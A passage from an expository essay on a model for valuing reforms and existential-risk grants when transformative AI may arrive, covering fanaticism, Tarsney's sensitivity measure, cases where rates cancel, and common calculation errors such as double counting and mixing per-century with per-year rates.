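In the two-branch example with the same σ throughout, nearly all the value depends on the reform's effect outliving the transition and the new world being the stable one. If survival is all or nothing, the effect has a one in 120 chance of outliving the transition, and the chance of both is about one in 12,000. This assumes that the campaign succeeds. If it had only a 10% chance of success, the chance of all three would be about one in 120,000.

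Tarsney proposes a way to measure how far a choice depends on such chances. List each option's possible outcomes from worst to best. Remove the worst outcomes up to a probability of μ and the best up to the same probability, and calculate the expected values again. The smallest μ that changes which option is best is μ*, and the score is

1 − 2μ*

A score close to 1 means that extreme and very improbable outcomes decide the choice. For example, the reform has a much higher expected value than a health programme that is certain to be worth 100, but it loses that advantage once μ reaches about 7×10⁻⁵, or one in 14,000, which gives a score of 0.99986. Tarsney offers the measure only as a rough guide, because ordinary choices between two almost equally good options also get high scores.

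Tarsney thinks the survival grant's advantage could depend on a combination of assumptions with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or less. Someone more optimistic might believe that a million dollars lowers the risk of extinction by 10⁻⁷ and that each of the other favourable assumptions is more likely than not. They would then have to ignore a probability of 10⁻⁸ or more to prefer the health grant.

Philosophers use "fanaticism" for letting an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough gain outweigh a sure benefit. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, considers it a problem to prefer actions that almost certainly won't work to certain, moderate benefits. Friedman and colleagues argue that people who accept such reasoning cannot easily avoid applying it to more extreme cases. If a stranger claimed magical powers and promised an unimaginably large number of happy lives in return for some money,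 that offer would outweigh every other consideration unless the chance that the stranger was honest was almost exactly zero. Friedman and colleagues suspect that most longtermists would refuse to pay, and so already limit how small a probability they will act on.

Refusing to let tiny probabilities of enormous gains decide a choice also has drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that any theory of uncertain choices must have at least one of three unattractive features: it recommends giving up any sure benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of an enormous gain, it allows people to pass up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk, or it ranks A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that the alternatives to the first feature, fanaticism, are worse. People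 who reject it may have to treat choices with the same structure differently, or let their decisions depend on distant events that they cannot affect. They may even have to accept judgements that they know they would reject if they learned more.

Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes a position between these, holding that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks but rules out the most comprehensive forms of both fanaticism and its opposite. In the earlier paper, Tarsney suggests that how small a probability people may ignore depends on how uncertain they are about all the value in the world that their choice doesn't affect. The more uncertain they are, the less they may depart from expected value. Tarsney thinks this uncertainty is probably great enough to require even opponents of fanaticism to prioritise preventing extinction when expected value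 favours it, but considers the case borderline.

For most uses of the switching model, the source of the probability is more troubling than its size. People reasonably insure against one in 12,000 risks when records show how often such losses occur. Here the probability comes from multiplying a guess about the transition by a guess about a world that does not exist yet. A guess of 0.01% for the stable branch would be no easier to refute than one of 1%. Friedman and colleagues quote the writer Scott Alexander, who makes the similar point that longtermists "can't reliably calculate numbers that low". A person may therefore accept expected value as a principle and still give little weight to a particular estimate.

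### What to report

No single number can convey all this, so an analyst should publish three things. One is a table of total values for fixed rates from 0.1 to 10⁻⁹, so that readers can look up the total for the rate they find most plausible.

Another is the pair of thresholds for r₁, with the probability that the true rate lies below each. Under the log-uniform distribution, there is a 75% chance that r₁ is below the baseline threshold of 0.001, where most of the value comes after arrival, and a 66% chance that it is below 0.0002, where AI makes the reform more valuable. These probabilities depend much less on the lowest rates than the expected value does. Extending the distribution down to 10⁻¹² raises the 66% to 75% but multiplies the expected value by more than 700.

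The third is how much of the value each branch supplies, under more than one set of assumptions. For the two-branch example the report might look like this:

| Assumptions | Before arrival | After arrival, 99% branch | After arrival, 1% branch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.01 in both branches, no limit | 8.33 | 0.83 | 8,333 | 8,342 |
| σ = 0.0001 in the 1% branch | 8.33 | 0.83 | 83 | 92 |
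| Limit of a million years | 8.33 | 0.83 | 83 | 92 |
| Both changes | 8.33 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 10 |

Two changes that many people would find reasonable reduce the first total from thousands of years of benefit to ten, most of which comes before AI arrives. If the analyst is also unsure which hazard curve to use, they should repeat the table for each one, because Sepulveda-Jimenez found that a model's structure can matter more than uncertainty about its inputs.

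## Comparing interventions with the model and finding its common errors

Changing the assumed rate after arrival can change the value of a single reform by a factor of a million, but it may not change how two reforms compare, because the same rate appears in both totals.

### When the rate after arrival cancels

In the switching equation, the value of an intervention after AI arrives is [λ/(r₀ + λ)] · σ · v₁/r₁. If two interventions face the same rates before and after arrival, the ratio of their long-run values depends only on σ·v₁. Suppose one reform has a σ of 0.05 and is worth 1 a year after arrival, while another has a σ of 0.01 and is worth 3. The first has 0.05/0.03, or 1.7 times, the long-run value of the second, whether r₁ is 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁹. Comparing their long-run values therefore requires estimates of σ and v₁, but not of r₁. Even if their rates before arrival differ, the ratio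 changes by less than a factor of two when λ is 0.1 and both values of r₀ lie between 0.005 and 0.1.

Ord, in *Robust longterm comparisons*, proves a similar result for discounting. The starting point is a paper by the economist Charles Jones on whether the economic gains from AI could justify a risk of extinction, in which the discount rate drops out of the answer. Ord writes the value of the future as the quality of life at each date, multiplied by the population, a discount factor and the chance that humanity has survived until then, and summed over all dates. If a technology makes life k times better at every date, the whole sum becomes k times larger. If humanity has only a probability s of surviving the technology's development, the gamble is worth taking when

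s · k > 1

The population, the discount factor and the survival curve all cancel, whatever their shapes. This implies that a technology that made life ten times better would be worth up to a 90% chance of extinction, which Ord finds disconcerting. Even if that risk were worth taking, there might be a much safer way to get the same technology.

The cancellation holds only if the choice leaves later risks unchanged. It also fails for questions about timing, such as how many years of delay a given reduction in risk is worth.

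In the switching model, uncertainty about r₁ cancels too, provided that σ does not vary with it. In the earlier example, r₁ is 0.01 (the unstable world) with a probability of 99% and 10⁻⁸ (the stable world) with a probability of 1%. Suppose one reform has a σ of 0.01 in both worlds, and another has a σ of 0.02 in the unstable world and zero in the stable one. The second reform has almost twice the average σ, but the first has about 5,000 times the long-run value of the second, because only the first can survive in the stable world, where differences last.

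### Choosing between near-term and long-run benefits

The rate after arrival matters most when one intervention does more good soon and the other does more good later. Let A be a health programme worth 100 a year before and after arrival, with σ = 0.0001. Let B be a constitutional reform worth 1 a year, with σ = 0.1. The rates r₀ and λ keep their baseline values of 0.02 and 0.1.

Before AI arrives, A is worth 833 and B is worth 8.3. After arrival, A is worth 0.0083/r₁ and B is worth 0.083/r₁, so B's long-run value is ten times A's at any r₁. But B has the higher total only if r₁ is low enough:

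| Rate after arrival (r₁) | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 834 | 17 |
| 10⁻³ | 842 | 92 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 917 | 842 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1,667 | 8,342 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 9,167 | 83,342 |

To find the break-even rate, divide B's advantage in σ·v₁ by A's advantage in v₀, and multiply by λ:

r₁ < 0.1 × (0.1 − 0.01) / (100 − 1) ≈ 9.1×10⁻⁵

B is therefore better if nullifying events happen less than once every 11,000 years on average. An analyst who cannot estimate r₁ to within a factor of ten may still be able to tell whether it is above or below this rate.

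The break-even rate is proportional to λ, the rate at which AI arrives. It is 1.8×10⁻⁵ when λ is 0.02 a year and 8.2×10⁻⁴ when λ is 0.9. Forecasts of arrival hardly affect the value of a very durable reform, but they can change whether it is a better choice to fund than a health programme, because early arrival cuts short the programme's main benefits.

If r₁ is uncertain, B has the higher expected value when the average duration after arrival exceeds 11,000 years. Even a small chance of a very low r₁ can raise the average that far. For example, if r₁ is probably 0.01, a one in 9,200 chance that it is 10⁻⁸ gives A and B the same expected value. Anyone who does not count benefits more than 11,000 years after arrival should choose A, however low r₁ is.

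Sometimes the near-term benefits alone are enough to decide between interventions. Tarsney's model gives the million-dollar survival grant no near-term value, but Friedman and colleagues point out that extinction would also kill everyone alive. With 7 billion people who have about 40 years left each, that is a loss of 280 billion years of life. (They give 28 billion by mistake.) The health grant adds 10,000 years of life, so the survival grant does as much for people now alive if it lowers the chance of extinction in the near future by about 3.6×10⁻⁸. Tarsney's cautious estimate of its effect, 2×10⁻¹⁴, is far below this, but the most optimistic published estimate, 10⁻⁷, is above it. Someone who accepts the optimistic estimate and thinks the danger is near can prefer the survival grant without any view about r₁.

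### Survival and reform may have different rates

The rate of nullifying events does not cancel out of a comparison if one intervention's effects are easier to reverse. Tarsney uses this point to rank projects within longtermism. Because this rate affects value so much, there is a strong but not conclusive reason to aim at states that would last and whose alternatives would last too. Reducing existential risk may therefore be worth more than reforming institutions or changing social values, which people can more easily undo or achieve later.

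If r₁ is 10⁻⁶ for survival and 10⁻⁴ for a reform, the effect on survival lasts a hundred times as long as the effect of the reform. If value also grows with the cube of time, the effect on survival is worth 100 million times as much, because it lasts into the period when civilisation is largest. However, Tarsney offers the difference in rates as an intuition and does not estimate either.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill disputes the intuition. He argues that AI could make some values and institutions about as persistent as extinction, so that their effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime.

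A little algebra shows what this would require. Let e be the yearly rate of extinction after the transition, and c the rate at which a surviving society would either abandon the reform or come to it independently. Extinction ends the reform's effect as well, so the reform's r₁ is e + c. Ignoring the chance that another civilisation replaces humanity, the r₁ for survival is just e. The effect on survival then lasts longer by a factor of

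(e + c)/e = 1 + c/e

If e is 10⁻⁵ and c is 10⁻⁶, the factor is only 1.1, and MacAskill is right for practical purposes. If c is 10⁻³, the factor is 101. If AI lowers the extinction rate to 10⁻⁹, even a c of 10⁻⁶ gives a factor of about 1,000. The lower the extinction rate, the more stable institutions have to be for reform to keep up with survival. Whether they will be that stable after the transition is disputed, and Tarsney's ranking is only as strong as the case for a high c.

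The ranking also supports AI safety less than it may seem to. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that someone who believes only the end of civilisation has permanent effects would have no reason to prioritise aligning AI, because civilisation would probably continue under an AI that took over. Anyone who ranks preventing an AI takeover above reform has to argue that control over civilisation is harder to reverse than its laws are.

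A reform that helps humanity survive can have lasting effects even if the law itself is repealed. *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, by Muñoz Morán, mentions a bill restricting the computing power used for AI that the next government repeals after five years, and a shield against asteroids that might protect Earth for thousands of years. Muñoz Morán uses "persistence" to mean how long an action keeps lowering the risk, which is different from how long its effect lasts. In one of the report's worked examples, the extinction risk is 0.2229% a year for a century and 0.01% a year afterwards, until the world ends after 10,000 years. Halving the risk for the first five years is then worth about 29 years of civilisation at its present value. Nearly all of this value comes after the five years, because humanity, once saved, does not need the law to remain in force. An analyst who treated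 the bill's repeal as a nullifying event would therefore miss almost all of the benefit.

### Counting the arrival of AI twice

Several mistakes can produce a wrong answer from a correct equation. One is to include the arrival of AI in both r₀ and λ. If someone has already added AI to the baseline r₀, raising it from 0.02 to 0.12, the value before arrival becomes

1/(0.12 + 0.1) = 4.5

instead of 8.3. The chance that the difference is still intact when AI arrives falls from 83% to 45%, so the value after arrival is also too low by 45%.

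It is easy to count AI twice when taking r₀ from another source. For example, Clancy estimates that a policy's predictable effects end at a rate of 2% a year, but 1.6 percentage points of that come from transformative AI and don't belong in r₀. An analyst can check for double counting by estimating how long the effect would last if AI never arrived. If the analyst expects fifty years but has set r₀ to 0.12, which implies about eight, r₀ already includes AI.

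### Mixing centuries and years

Tarsney gives rates per year, while Thorstad's *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* gives them per century, so confusing the two produces a hundredfold error. Muñoz Morán, who extended the century-based model and converted it to years, sets the risk after the dangerous period at 0.01% a year in the example above. In Thorstad's model, 0.01% would be the risk per century, or 10⁻⁶ a year. Civilisation's chance of lasting a million years is about 4×10⁻⁴⁴ at 0.01% a year and 37% at 10⁻⁶ a year, and the baseline reform is worth 92 and 8,340 respectively.

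Muñoz Morán warns that the growth of value also needs its time units converted. If value is proportional to the cube of the number of centuries, entering years instead overstates later values by a factor of a million.

Dividing a risk per century by 100 gives almost exactly the yearly rate when the risk is small, but a risk of 90% per century is 2.3% a year, not 0.9%. Friedman and colleagues complain that effective altruists often state risks over different periods, which makes them hard to compare. Tarsney assumes that humanity's full effort could add one percentage point to its chance of surviving a thousand years. Friedman and colleagues convert this to removing a risk of about 0.1% per century, which they consider well below any existential risk that worries effective altruists. The simplest safeguard is to write the average wait beside every rate, because "one event in 10,000 years"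 is harder to misread than "0.01%".

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, criticises a related confusion between cumulative risk, over the whole future, and risk in a single period. Suppose extinction risk is 20% in every century and someone cuts this century's risk to 18%. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by two percentage points, but its chance of surviving ten centuries rises only from 10.7% to 11.0%. An analyst who credits the action with a two-point gain for all time ignores the risk in later centuries. Thorstad lists ignoring this background risk as a separate mistake. The third is neglecting how population changes, which in the switching model would distort v₁. Thorstad argues that correcting all three lowers the value of reducing existential risk substantially below leading estimates.

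The same confusion can arise with a reform. If a campaign raises by ten percentage points the chance that a right is in force in ten years, its lasting effect still depends on how much of that increase survives the transition and everything after it.

### Using one σ for unlike interventions

Applying a single AI discount to every grant, as a funder may want to do, removes the trade-off between A and B. If both receive a σ of 0.01, A is worth exactly a hundred times as much as B at every r₁. The sign of this mistake is a ranking that follows present annual benefits and never changes with r₁. Using a single r₁ for survival and reform hides Tarsney's point in the same way.

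One programme can also have several effects with different values of σ. Malaria control, for example, saves children's lives and keeps their region free of malaria. The analyst should calculate each effect separately, with its own v₀, v₁, σ and rates, and add the totals.

### Interventions that change the rates

The switching equation assumes that the intervention does not affect the arrival of AI or later nullifying events, but many interventions are meant to do so. Forethought's examples include limits on computing power to delay AGI and clauses that make treaties lapse unless governments renew them.

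Lowering λ in the model shows how slower AI arrival changes the value of some other reform, not the value of a treaty to slow AI. The totals leave out the treaty's purpose, which is to make a good outcome more likely. An analyst who lowers λ from 0.1 to 0.05 in the baseline, with r₁ at 10⁻⁶, would see the total fall from 8,340 to 7,160 and could wrongly conclude that the treaty does harm. Renewal clauses lead to a similar error. They deliberately raise r₁, which lowers the value of every reform in the model, even though their benefit is that bad laws can end.

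The correction is to compare the long-run outcomes directly. For each outcome, take the change in its probability, multiply it by how much better that outcome is than some fixed reference outcome, and add the results:

long-run gain = Σ ΔPᵢ · (Vᵢ − V_ref)

The changes in probability sum to zero, so the value of each outcome can be measured relative to any one of them. Suppose the treaty raises the chance of a lasting open society from 50% to 52%, lowers the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 30% to 29%, and lowers the chance of extinction from 20% to 19%. If these outcomes are worth 100, 20 and 0, the long-run gain is 0.02 × 100 − 0.01 × 20, or 1.8. The treaty's total value also includes any costs and benefits before arrival. Each long-run value depends on how long that outcome lasts, so r₁ usually does not cancel here.

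If an action also changes how good an outcome is, the calculation needs another term. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the value of the future if humanity avoids it, with P′ and K′ for the same quantities after the action. Forethought splits the gain into

(P′ − P) · K + P′ · (K′ − K)

Its example is a strong world government that would end a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century but make the future 5% worse at every later date, by reducing diversity and entrenching authoritarian control. If K is 1, the lower risk adds 0.01 and the worse future subtracts 0.05, so the net loss is 0.04. Under a principle of simply minimising existential risk, the government would still be the better choice.

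But the example counts only this century's reduction in risk. A government that can stop bioterrorists now could presumably stop them in later centuries too. If value is proportional to how long civilisation lasts, the government becomes the better choice once it makes civilisation last about 5% longer on average.
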